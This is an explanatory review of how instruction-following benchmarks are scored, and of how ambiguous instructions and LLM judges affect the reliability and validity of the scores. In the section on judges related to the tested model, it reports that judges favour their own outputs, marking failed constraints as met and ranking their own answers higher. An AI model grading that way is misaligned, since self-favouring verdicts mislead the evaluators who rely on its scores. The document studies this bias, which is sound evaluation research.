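# Reliability of LLM-as-judge scoring when benchmark instructions are ambiguous

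## How instruction-following benchmarks are scored

An instruction-following benchmark is a fixed set of test requests for measuring how well a language model does what its users ask. Each test case, or item, contains an instruction, any document or earlier conversation the model needs, and the criteria for grading the response. Evaluators run a model on every item, grade each response and publish the average. The grader can be a person, a short program (a code checker) or a second language model (an LLM judge, or just a judge). Judges now do much of this grading, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls them the dominant way of evaluating language models.

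Take an invented item. The instruction reads: "Summarise the report in three bullet points and keep it under 50 words." The report, which comes with the instruction, is about a town's buses. A model opens with the line "Here is a summary of the report:" and continues:

- Bus ridership rose 12 percent last year, mostly on the two new night routes.
- Late arrivals also increased, because the council has not yet replaced the drivers who retired.
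- The council should hire forty more drivers before it adds any further night bus routes.

The item's author has also written a rubric, a set of criteria for the grader, which here consists of three yes/no questions: Does the response have exactly three bullet points? Is it under 50 words? Does every bullet match the report? The grader's decision, on one question or on the whole response, is called a verdict. If the bullets match the report, the answers to the first and third questions are yes. The second is harder to answer because the bullets total 44 words, the opening line brings the total to 51, and the instruction doesn't specify whether "it" includes the opening line. A grader who counts everything answers no, so the response meets two of the three criteria and fails if the benchmark requires all three. If the model passes 130 of the benchmark's 200 items, the published score is 65%,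 and reversing this verdict would change the score by half a percentage point.

### Code checkers

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check without a language model. According to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), earlier evaluations had mostly relied on human preferences or on judges, which were expensive and hard to reproduce. Zhou and colleagues also pointed out that instructions such as "write with a funny tone" have no clear standard. They therefore chose 25 types of instruction that a few lines of code can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, and spread them over 541 prompts. In *IFEval*, the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Evals library gives the example of a prompt that asks for a summary of a Wikipedia page on a medieval count, with more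 than 300 words, no commas and at least three highlighted sections. The program checks those three requirements but not what the summary says about the count.

IFEval produces four scores from one set of responses. The instruction-level score is the share of individual instructions that the model followed, while the prompt-level score gives credit only when the model followed every instruction in the prompt. Each has a strict and a loose version. The strict check tests the response unchanged. The loose check tests eight versions of the response, covering every combination of removing asterisks, the first line and the last line (including removing nothing), and passes the response if any version passes. GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the strict prompt-level measure but 85.4% on the loose instruction-level one.

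A checker of this kind fails the bus summary on the strict word limit but passes it on the loose one, because removing the opening line leaves 44 words. Zhou and colleagues concede that the loose check will also pass some responses that did break a word limit, and that very few instructions are fully checkable. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a naive text match marks it wrong. A code checker therefore applies one reasonable interpretation of the instruction, which the programmer chose in advance. Using the same interpretation every time makes the results repeatable, but other interpretations can still be reasonable.

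The other weakness of code checkers is that they don't test whether a response makes sense. Surge AI (2025) points to an IFEval prompt that asks for a research proposal of at least 250 words without commas or the letter "c"; a page of nonsense could earn full marks. Surge AI helped build a rival benchmark and has an interest in the comparison, but independent evidence supports the point. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, tested a dummy "model" that answers every prompt with the same meaningless string of letters. It scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 scored by GPT-2, a real but very old language model.

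IFBench addresses a different problem: developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 constraint types. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted that models with as few as two billion parameters already scored above 80% on IFEval. They wrote 58 new constraints and attached them to requests from real users to make 300 prompts. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question in the response. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models of the time, scored below 50%, so a good part of the earlier high scores probably reflected practice on familiar constraints. Code still does all the grading, and Pyatkin and colleagues kept only constraints that a function could easily check.

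### Judges and rubrics

No simple program can answer the third question about the bus summary, whether the bullets match the report, but a judge can attempt it. In the simplest setup, the judge receives the instruction and the response and decides whether the response is good enough. This involves deciding what the instruction required, which requirements matter, and whether the response met them. A rubric sets out the requirements and which of them matter in advance, so the judge only has to decide whether the response met them.

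*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is a useful case because its designers tried both methods. The benchmark contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each ending in a user request that the tested model must answer. Some conversations test whether the model still follows an instruction from the first turn. Others test whether it uses facts the user gave earlier, edits the right version of a document or stays consistent with its own earlier statements. In one conversation, a user mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. A good response avoids nuts, even though the last request does not mention them.

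For each item, a person wrote one yes/no question that the judge can answer from the final response alone. For the dessert item, the question is whether any of the recipes contains nuts. The paper generally treats "yes" as a pass, but the passing answer to this question has to be "no". With these questions, the judge's verdicts matched those of experienced human raters about 94% of the time. When the judge instead received the full conversation and a general description of what counts as passing, agreement fell to 36 or 37%.

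Better wording explains only part of this very large gap. The two set-ups also differ in how much text the judge has to handle. More importantly, the person who wrote the nut question had already done the hard part by recognising that the allergy mattered, so the judge only had to look for nuts. However, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues had to leave out items whose question was itself too hard for current judges, and a question about nuts will not detect other faults in a recipe.

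*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, applies the same idea to longer lists of demands. Human experts wrote 1,645 prompts and a rubric of up to 20 criteria for each. The same person wrote the prompt and its rubric to keep them consistent. A judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, then checks each criterion separately. One rubric from the paper's material for training judges has seven questions about a list of hikes in the Ozarks, including whether the list has five to eight hikes, whether they run from shortest to longest, and whether each trail name is bold, italicized and underlined. The example response gets six yeses, and one no because its trail names are only in bold.

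AdvancedIF passes a response only if it satisfies every criterion, so a response that meets six of seven fails, whereas averaging over criteria would give it 86%. The all-or-nothing rule suits users who need everything they asked for, but it also makes the result more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each criterion, with independent errors, a response that meets all seven will get seven yeses only about 70% of the time (0.95^7). One badly worded criterion can also cause a response to fail wrongly, even if the other six are clear.

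### Which benchmarks are still in use

IFEval dates from when GPT-4 was new, and He and colleagues already describe it as saturated, meaning that the best models score too near the top for it to separate them. Researchers still use it. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (August 2026) reports results on IFEval, IFBench and FollowBench, a 2024 benchmark that uses a judge where code can't do the scoring. Scale AI's early test, a private set of 1,054 prompts, has been deprecated since January 2025, according to Scale Labs' *Instruction Following* page.

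Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, wrote on May 11 that the benchmark had not saturated. Five weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, dropped it from its main index because it considered the benchmark saturated, though it still runs the test on new models. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page is 83.3%. The best AdvancedIF result has risen from 77.9% in the original paper to 86.7% on Mercor's *AdvancedIF* leaderboard. MultiChallenge also remains in use, in a version that Gupta and Siegel (2026) revised in *MultiChallenge Update*, partly to remove ambiguity.

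### Agreement, and agreement by chance

The 94% for MultiChallenge is a raw agreement rate, the share of responses on which judge and human gave the same verdict. Raw agreement is easy to understand and easy to overrate. Suppose a judge and a human each grade the same 100 responses:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: pass** | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| **Human: fail** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
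| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The judge and the human agree on 85 of the 100 responses, but the judge failed only half of the 20 that the human failed. A judge that passed every response would have reached 80% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall pass rate:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

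In the example, both would pass a response by chance 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the time and fail it 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the time, so chance agreement is 71%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the judge that passes everything gets, means agreement no better than chance.

Real judges can be much like this one. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, an older benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two responses, and found that "85% agreement" corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.48. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the raw figure excludes comparisons that people had called a tie.

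MultiChallenge does rather well on the same test. Its human raters passed only about 23% of responses, so a judge that failed everything would agree with them about 77% of the time. Even so, the published averages imply a kappa near 0.83 for the judge with written questions. The judge without them agreed with the raters only 37% of the time, which is worse than always answering "fail". For agreement to be that low, it must have passed more than half of the responses that people had failed. It was far too lenient, presumably because it missed the same buried details as the models it was grading.

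### Reliability and validity

Kappa is symmetric between the two raters, so it cannot show which of them is wrong. Evaluators therefore distinguish a score's reliability from its validity. Reliability is how far scores stay the same when someone repeats the grading or changes details that should not matter. Validity is how far a score supports the claim people make from it, here that a model follows instructions well.

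LLM judges are often less reliable than code. Zhou and Shbita report that on ComplexBench, which mixes code checks with judging, scores for identical responses moved by up to 2% when the same judge regraded them with different random seeds. Their dummy model's meaningless string of letters got a stable score on IFEval, which is scored by code, but that score was no evidence that the model could follow an instruction.

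A judge can also correctly answer a question that doesn't measure what the benchmark is meant to measure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count false claims by AI agents working in a team. The judge looked for any statement incompatible with the facts, so it could blame an agent for a teammate's mistake that the agent had only reported. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring. Adding more judges would not have helped, and *FUSE* (2026) makes the general point that agreement among judges can't replace agreement with human experts. The problem extends well beyond judges. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found widespread gaps in validity.

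### The four readers of an item

At least four parties must interpret a benchmark item. The item's author knows what the instruction was meant to require and writes the criteria. The tested model sees the instruction and its context but normally not the rubric. The judge sees the response and the criteria but not always the instruction. In the original MultiChallenge, it saw only one rubric question and the final response. The people who check the judge give their own verdicts, which are compared with the judge's to measure agreement. When code grades the response, the programmer who wrote it interprets the item instead of the judge.

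In the bus summary example, the author may have cared only about the length of the bullets, and the model may have understood the request the same way. The judge counts all 51 words and answers no. If a human checker also counts every word, the item counts as agreement in the benchmark's agreement rate. Human–judge agreement compares only the judge with the human checker, so it can be perfect on an item that the author and the model both read differently.

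## What makes an instruction ambiguous

An instruction is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings. The cause may be a word with several meanings, a sentence whose words readers can group in more than one way, or a pronoun that could refer to more than one thing. *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, by Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues, gives an example from software specification: "The system shall delete the user and send the notification within a month." The deadline may cover both the deletion and the notification, or the notification alone. "Month" could mean 30 days, 31 days or the same date in the next month, and the last reading leaves a deadline counted from January 30 unclear because February has no 30th.

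The bus-summary item has the same kind of problem. Its instruction was "Summarise the report in three bullet points and keep it under 50 words", where "it" is ambiguous. A reader may apply the limit to the whole response, to the three bullets together, or to each bullet separately. The last reading is the least natural, because "it" is singular and the bullets are plural, but a user with three boxes to fill on a slide could well mean that.

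| Response | Limit covers whole response | Limit covers bullets together | Limit covers each bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line plus 44 words of bullets (51 in all) | fail | pass | pass |
| Three 30-word bullets, no opening line | fail | fail | pass |
| Three 12-word bullets, no opening line | pass | pass | pass |
| Three 60-word bullets, no opening line | fail | fail | fail |

A word limit on a bulleted summary is ambiguous if it could apply to each bullet or to the whole summary. A model that applies the limit to each bullet can write three 30-word bullets and stay well within it, while a judge that applies it to the whole summary counts 90 words, nearly twice the number allowed. They disagree about whether the response complies, even though both counted correctly.

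### Problems that look like ambiguity

Bach's *Ambiguity* (1998) lists vagueness, unclarity and inexplicitness among the things people may confuse with ambiguity. Zhou and Shbita group underspecified, ambiguous and subjective tasks under one label, "ill-defined". This is adequate for their argument that scores on such tasks are hard to interpret, but a benchmark author has to know which fault an item has to repair it.

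The instruction "Keep it short" is vague because no exact length separates short summaries from long ones, even though 20 words is short and 400 is not. Gervasi and colleagues describe ambiguity as a discrete set of meanings and vagueness as a continuous range. Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for language-model tests in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*. They describe ambiguous instructions as giving too little information to identify one interpretation, and vague ones as not showing where the boundary lies. An author can fix an ambiguous instruction by choosing one meaning and a vague one by setting a cut-off. The cut-off has to appear in the instruction as well as the rubric, or the model being tested still has to guess it.

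An instruction can also have a clear meaning but leave out information. "Summarise the report" does not specify whether the summary is for councillors or passengers. In a comparable example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), someone who plans to visit "one of my sisters" has not said which one, but the phrase has a single clear meaning. A summary for either audience follows the instruction, so a fair rubric accepts both. The gap is more serious if the model can't do the task at all, for example because the author forgot to attach the report.

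Two instructions can each be clear and still be impossible to follow together. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, found several such prompts in IFEval. One requests a plot about two people who swap fingerprints, bans commas from the response, and tells the model to begin by repeating the request word for word, even though the request contains commas. Dong and colleagues treated the two constraints as incompatible and removed the ban. However, the prompt also says that the model can give its "response" after repeating the request, so a reader could apply the ban only to the part after the repetition. The constraints would then be compatible, and the fault would be an ambiguity that the checking code resolves in the strictest way.

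Readers can agree on what a subjective criterion such as "make the summary engaging" means and still disagree about whether a particular summary meets it. This may lead to rating indeterminacy, where more than one verdict on the same response is reasonable.

An instruction can be difficult without causing disagreement about what it means. "Summarise the report in exactly 49 words without using the letter e" has one reading, and a model that writes 52 words has failed it. A low pass rate is therefore weak evidence that an item is ambiguous.

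### When ambiguity can change a score

Many ambiguities do no harm. Gervasi and colleagues point out that a software requirement can be ambiguous for one purpose and not for another. If developers could build a feature in several ways that all cost the same, the requirement is ambiguous for the people building it but not for the people estimating its cost. A benchmark's purpose is to produce verdicts, so an ambiguity in its instructions matters if different readings could change a verdict.

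That gives a test. An item has score-relevant ambiguity if there are two reasonable readings, A and B, and a plausible response y, such that

verdict(y, A) ≠ verdict(y, B)

Both qualifications are needed. Somebody can misread any item, so every item would count as ambiguous without "reasonable". The word "plausible" keeps good items from being labeled ambiguous because of strange responses, such as a summary with hyphens between all its words. That summary might count as a single word under some conventions, but no competent model would write it.

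In practice, the author lists the readings and looks for a response that passes under one and fails under another. This is easy for the bus summary, because three bullets of under 50 words each can total up to 147 words. If the total is 50 or more, the summary passes when the limit applies to each bullet and fails when it applies to all three together. Plenty of ordinary summaries fall in that range.

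The word "word" is also slightly ambiguous, since some people would not count the numeral "12". This matters only for a response right at the limit, such as one with 50 words including a single numeral. Strictly speaking, this ambiguity also passes the test, which can show that an ambiguity could change a verdict but not how often it will. That depends on what models write and on the scoring rule. If a response must meet every criterion and has already failed one, a disputed word limit does not affect the overall verdict.

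### Hard cases

The most literal reading of the bus instruction is also the least plausible. The only singular noun phrase before "it" is "the report", so the instruction could be read as asking for the town's own report to be kept under 50 words. No user would mean this, so the reading can be ruled out without looking at any responses. A milder example is an IFEval prompt that asks for two jokes about rockets. IFEval's code rejects two identical jokes, and Dong and colleagues changed the wording to "two different jokes". Telling the same joke twice arguably satisfied the original wording, but few readers would accept that answer and few models would give it. The change is harmless and probably didn't affect anyone's score.

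Context or convention can also settle which reading is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "I ordered filet mignon" leaves open whether the meat should be cooked, and that raw meat would annoy the customer in a restaurant but not at a butcher's. Suppose the user adds that the summary has to fit a 50-word box on the council's website. The limit can then no longer apply to each bullet separately, but it is still unclear whether the opening line counts, because the user might paste in only the bullets. The 51-word response therefore still passes on one reading and fails on the other. Context also helps only a reader who has it, and the original MultiChallenge judge was not given the earlier conversation.

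A rubric can be ambiguous even when the instruction is clear. Suppose the user writes "Give me three bullet points, each under 50 words" and the rubric question is "Is it under 50 words?" Three 30-word bullets do what the user asked, but a judge could fail them because they total 90 words. This item has score-relevant ambiguity, because an item includes its grading criteria. The model cannot avoid this ambiguity, however carefully it reads the request.

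A clear rubric can also contain a requirement that is missing from the instruction. In 29 IFEval prompts that require all capitals or all lowercase, the checking code also required English, which the prompts did not specify. Another prompt requested at least five sections, while the code accepted exactly five. Dong and colleagues rewrote the prompts to match the code. In these items, the instruction and the criterion each have one meaning, but the two meanings differ. The items look ambiguous because a response can follow the instruction and still fail. The author can fix this only by stating the extra requirement in the instruction or dropping it from the criterion.

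Deciding whether a requirement was "never mentioned" takes some judgement. In the MultiChallenge dessert item, a reader can fairly infer the ban on nuts from what the user said earlier. An English request for a poem in capitals doesn't rule out a poem in French, but most readers would expect English, which is probably why the mismatch went unnoticed.

### Ambiguity that misleads readers

Requirements engineers, who specify what a software system must do, have long dealt with a similar problem. If the customer and the programmer interpret a sentence differently, the programmer may build the wrong system. But treating every ambiguous sentence as a defect is impractical, because most pronouns could grammatically refer to more than one thing and readers usually agree on the right one. *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2010) continues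 work that Chantree and colleagues began in 2006. It calls an ambiguity "nocuous" if different people interpret it differently and "innocuous" if they all interpret it the same way.

Yang and colleagues asked readers to interpret each phrase and calculated the share who chose each interpretation. They classed an ambiguity as nocuous if no interpretation's share exceeded a set threshold. Of 17 computing professionals who read "security and privacy requirements", 12 chose one grouping, one chose the other and four called the phrase ambiguous. With 71% choosing the leading interpretation, the phrase is innocuous at a threshold of 70% and nocuous at 80%. Yang and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold for safety-critical systems than for cookbooks.

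*Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2011) later applied the method to pronouns, which makes it especially relevant to "keep it under 50 words". At least 13 people judged each of 200 examples from 11 requirements documents. All the readers agreed on what "it" referred to in "A prototype exists for this process and it will be examined for reuse." In another sentence, they split seven to six over whether a "schema" or the "system behavior" was in manual override mode. When the threshold for agreement was 90% or more, over 60% of the examples were nocuous. The examples were chosen because they had several candidate referents, so this figure is not a good estimate of how common the problem is in ordinary text.

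Disagreement among readers does not by itself make an item unfair. In the pronoun study, fourteen readers divided evenly over whether "they" referred to "the CCSDS parameters" or to "these parameters" later in the same sentence, but both phrases meant the same parameters. Readers could also split over "it" in the bus instruction without affecting any score if the rubric checked only the number of bullets and their accuracy. Ambiguity is nocuous when readers interpret the text differently, but it is score-relevant only when that difference can affect the verdict.

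Even if 12 of 13 readers interpret a benchmark instruction the same way, the tested model and the judge may interpret it differently. If they were two readers drawn at random from a population with that split, they would choose different readings in 14% of cases (1 − (12/13)² − (1/13)²). With a seven-to-six split, they would differ about half the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real models are not random people, and two models from one company may well tend to interpret instructions the same way.

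### Text or readers?

Philosophers and linguists mostly treat ambiguity as a property of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes it to signs with several legitimate interpretations, and notes that a sentence can be ambiguous even when nobody is confused about what the speaker meant. This view has two advantages. An author can find possible readings by examining the wording, and a reading still counts even if one group of people overlooked it. If 10% of a population would take the minority reading, a panel of 13 has about a one-in-four chance of including nobody who would take it (0.9^13).

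Yang and colleagues argued in their 2011 paper that ambiguity is a joint property of a text and its readers' interpretations. The same requirement can be harmless among engineers who share background knowledge but mislead a translator who lacks it. They also observed that no individual reader can tell that others have understood a sentence differently. This is a serious problem for anyone who checks an item alone. The person who wrote the bus instruction, for example, may see nothing wrong with "it". Surveys, however, pick up mistakes as well as interpretations, so the researchers collected enough answers to tolerate one or two careless ones per sentence.

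Both views apply to benchmarks. The wording determines which readings are possible, and competent users of the kind the benchmark is supposed to represent determine which of those are reasonable. If every reader's interpretation counted, a judge could make an item ambiguous simply by misreading it. If these users all understand an instruction in one way and the judge applies another, the judge is wrong.

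### Sensitivity to wording

A model may handle a request correctly in one phrasing and fail it in another. It's tempting to conclude that the request was unclear, but the model may simply be unreliable. Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ to measure this kind of unreliability. For each IFEval prompt they produced nine "cousin" prompts, three of each of the following kinds:

- A rephrasing keeps the task and constraints but changes the words. "Write a blog post" about sleeping well becomes a request for a "blog-style article", still of at least 400 words.
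- A distractor adds a compatible demand, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which the code does not grade.
- A reconfiguration changes a constraint or the task around it, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

A language model wrote the cousin prompts, and GPT-5-mini, given the grading code in its prompt, filtered out faulty ones. The measure, reliable@k, is 1 for a group of k prompts if the model passes all of them and 0 otherwise, averaged over the groups. A model that passes nine prompts in a group of ten therefore scores 0 for that group. With k = 1, reliable@k is ordinary accuracy.

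GPT-5 fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on reliable@10, a relative drop of 18.3%. The largest relative drop was 61.8%, for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that went from 58.0% to 22.2%. Zhou and Shbita report the 61.8% as a fall in IFEval scores when prompts are reformulated, for example by rephrasing or reordering. This overstates the effect of wording, because only a third of the cousin prompts are rephrasings and the figure compares passing one prompt with passing ten.

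Passing ten is harder even when the prompt never changes. Dong and colleagues ran each original prompt ten times on four models, with random sampling, and counted how often all ten responses passed:

| Model | Original prompt, once | Same prompt, all ten runs | Original and nine cousins, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
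| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

More than half of the drop for the three Qwen models, and about a third for Llama, appears even when the wording does not change. These shares are approximate, because the repeated runs used random sampling and the other two columns did not, but they show how misleading the headline figure can be. Rephrasing alone lowers the stronger models' pass rates fairly little. Llama passed the original and all three rephrasings 88.9% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the original and three distractor versions.

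The remaining failures don't have to come from ambiguity either. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many responses fail, although both limits are equally clear. Among the types of constraint, the instruction to write everything in capital letters had the biggest fall. Six models averaged 79.7% accuracy on it but passed all ten versions only 38.7% of the time. This instruction was one of the clearest in the set after Dong and colleagues had added the missing mention of English, so the failures came from inconsistent execution rather than misinterpretation.

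Conversely, a model that always writes 36-word summaries will pass every rewording of the bus instruction, even though the word "it" remains just as ambiguous. To find out whether ambiguity caused a failure, an evaluator must regrade the failed response under each reasonable reading. Three 30-word bullets pass under one reading, while a paragraph containing lowercase letters fails the all-capitals instruction under all of them.

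## How the model and the judge come to read an instruction differently

In the bus-summary item, the tested model may apply the 50-word limit to the bullets alone, while the judge, asked "Is it under 50 words?", takes "it" to mean the whole response and counts every word.

The model and the judge can interpret an ambiguous instruction differently for several reasons. They receive different texts, they may give different weight to the instruction's wording and its purpose, and they fill gaps with defaults from their own training. Researchers have measured some of these influences, while others are only plausible.

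### What each of them sees

The model responds to the instruction, but the judge scores that response against a rubric, which often contains additional criteria. *EvalAgent* (2025) distinguishes implicit criteria from explicit ones, which a reader can derive from the instruction or which are too obvious to state. In the bus item, "exactly three bullet points" is explicit. "Mentions the drivers who retired" would be implicit, and a model could only guess that the author wanted it.

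*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measures such guessing directly. The experiment used 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, stated only some of them in each prompt, and checked automatically whether the outputs met the rest. Models often met unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and this behaviour was more likely to get worse after a model update. Putting every requirement into one prompt also lowered performance, because the models had trouble with long, complex instructions.

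Even when the rubric adds nothing, copying a phrase into it can change what the phrase means. In the bus instruction, no earlier word refers to the response, so "it" most naturally means the summary. In the rubric, "it" follows the question "Does the response have exactly three bullet points?" and so obviously means the response. The judge is therefore asked about the response instead of the summary.

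The judge also sees a finished response, which may affect how it reads the instruction. It may apply a word limit to each bullet when the response has three 30-word bullets, but to the total when the response is 51 words long. This is plausible but lacks direct evidence. A good test would be to ask the same judge what the instruction means before and after it sees a response, and compare the answers.

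### Letter and purpose

A rule's wording and its purpose can conflict. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2025, last revised August 2026), Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan use the example of an apartment that bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates only the wording, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet violates only the purpose. In five experiments with 13 language models, they asked whether people in such stories had broken the rule.

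Every model gave weight to both wording and purpose, as human participants did, but the balance differed between models. One experiment recorded how often each model said that the rule had been broken:

| Case | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini Pro 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the wording only | 89–98% | 54–70% |
| Breaks the purpose only | 18–24% | 46–49% |

The ranges cover two versions of the prompt, one giving the model four seconds to answer and the other telling it to reflect for 15 seconds. Claude mostly followed the literal wording, while Gemini was much more divided between wording and purpose. These models are old, but the answers of four newer ones also depended on both. Higher reasoning effort made no detectable difference for most of the reasoning models, though it moved GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 somewhat towards purpose. The same model could therefore interpret an instruction differently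 as a test-taker and as a judge if evaluators run it at different reasoning settings.

Nunes and colleagues measured how models judge other people's conduct. They did not have one model write under an instruction and another grade the result, so applying their finding to benchmark scores requires an inference. The inference is fairly small, because a model that writes a summary to fit a slide and a judge that counts every word would differ in the same way as the two models in the table.

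Rubric wording raises the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes rating scales whose top level is an absolute, such as "Entirely accurate". In one dataset, one judge was stricter than human raters, seldom giving the top factuality level where they often did. In another, all five judges were more lenient, giving the absolute top level for coherence to five responses that people had labeled one level lower. The study did not test whether rewording the levels would remove these differences, so it does not show that the wording caused them.

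### Habits from training

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested how judges interpret a rule when given no guidance on how to read it. A rule against harm, for example, could cover only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well. The researchers asked five open models whether chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules from the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models.

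Each judge worked under three conditions: with no guidance, with an instruction to read the rule narrowly, and with an instruction to read it broadly. He, Nadeem and colleagues kept the conversations where the narrow and broad instructions produced opposite verdicts, and checked which one the unguided verdict matched. All five judges leaned towards broad readings overall, but to different degrees and not for every rule. Most gave a narrow reading to the rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism.

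For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. A single dissenter counts as disagreement, so these figures are higher than they would be for a pair of judges. If each of five judges independently gave the less common verdict 10% of the time, they would fail to agree in 41% of conversations. But to reach 85%, each judge would have to give the less common verdict more than 30% of the time, which is hard to attribute to occasional mistakes.

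The rates probably don't apply to benchmark instructions, which are typically much narrower than constitutional rules, but models still have different defaults when they read them. These defaults probably come from training, though comparing finished models cannot trace a default to particular training data.

### Judges related to the tested model

If habits of interpretation come from training, a judge from the same family as the tested model may well read the instruction the same way. It would then pass the 51-word bus summary, and nobody would have a reason to look at the item again and notice the ambiguity.

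The available experiments measure whether judges favour their own output, which is a slightly different question. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used IFEval, where code can check whether a response meets each constraint. When a response failed a constraint, judges could be more than 50% more likely to mark the constraint as met if the response was their own. Most IFEval constraints leave little to interpret, so a shared reading is unlikely to explain this bias. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective rubrics, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Shared readings could contribute there, but so could a preference for familiar style.

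*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), also on medical answers, compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the ranking outside judges gave it. Every judge favoured its own answer, and removing the rubric did not weaken the effect, which counts against a shared reading of the rubric as the main cause. The original question was not removed, however, and a judge could still share the tested model's understanding of it. Testing this would require items with two known readings and judges from both inside and outside the tested model's family.

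### Judges that apply their own idea of a criterion

In the cases so far, the text left the judge room for interpretation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that judges often apply their own idea of a criterion even when the prompt defines it.

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment behind that claim. The researchers damaged short texts in 18 ways, each of which should lower some qualities and leave others alone, and had human annotators check a sample. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a model trained for grading, then scored the original and damaged versions on 11 qualities. In one text, Brian tells Josh that other tablet brands are better than Apple. A damaged version has Brian call Apple the best brand, which is false but grammatical. Changes of this kind cut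 GPT-3.5's average grammar score by 2.78 points, nearly as much as real errors in verb forms did (2.97).

Hu and colleagues also varied how much detail the prompt gave about each quality, from a bare term to a list of what each score meant. GPT-3.5 behaved almost identically throughout, whereas the human annotators' judgements changed with the description. Telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion produced small, unstable improvements. Definitions mattered more for unfamiliar terms such as "non-hallucination", which suggests that the judges relied on existing associations for familiar ones.

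Later that year, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested more judges on eight datasets and 34 criteria. They measured the correlation between the judges' scores and human scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Judge | Asked only about "quality" | Given the criterion's name | Given the full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
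| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |

Naming the criterion helped all four judges. Adding the full rubric did almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo, helped the smaller Llama noticeably and made Phi-3 worse. Overall, Murugadoss and colleagues report an improvement of at most 4% from detailed rubrics.

This result is now mostly of historical interest, and it never clearly proved that judges ignore rubrics. If a rubric defines "coherence" in the usual way, a judge will give similar scores whether it follows the definition or ignores it. Murugadoss and colleagues themselves suggest that GPT-4's interpretation of the criteria already agreed with the human raters'.

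Researchers sometimes don't give the judge the same definition that the human annotators used. In SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, annotators rated fluency by the quality of individual sentences. Chehbouni and colleagues found that one later paper asked its judge to rate fluency by spelling, punctuation and word choice on a three-point scale, and that another gave its judge no definition of fluency. In such studies, a gap between judge and human scores may only mean that the judge and the annotators rated different things.

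A clearer test gives the judge a criterion that conflicts with how it would normally grade. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of criteria from HealthBench and had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, grade the same responses again. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another.

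Those figures are less damning than they look, because in most of the remaining cases the judge failed the response both times, and some of those verdicts may be right. For example, a response that names no dose fails both a criterion requiring the correct dose and one requiring an incorrect dose. The judge still did poorly when Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and supplied one response that met it and one that broke it. It got both right 37.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

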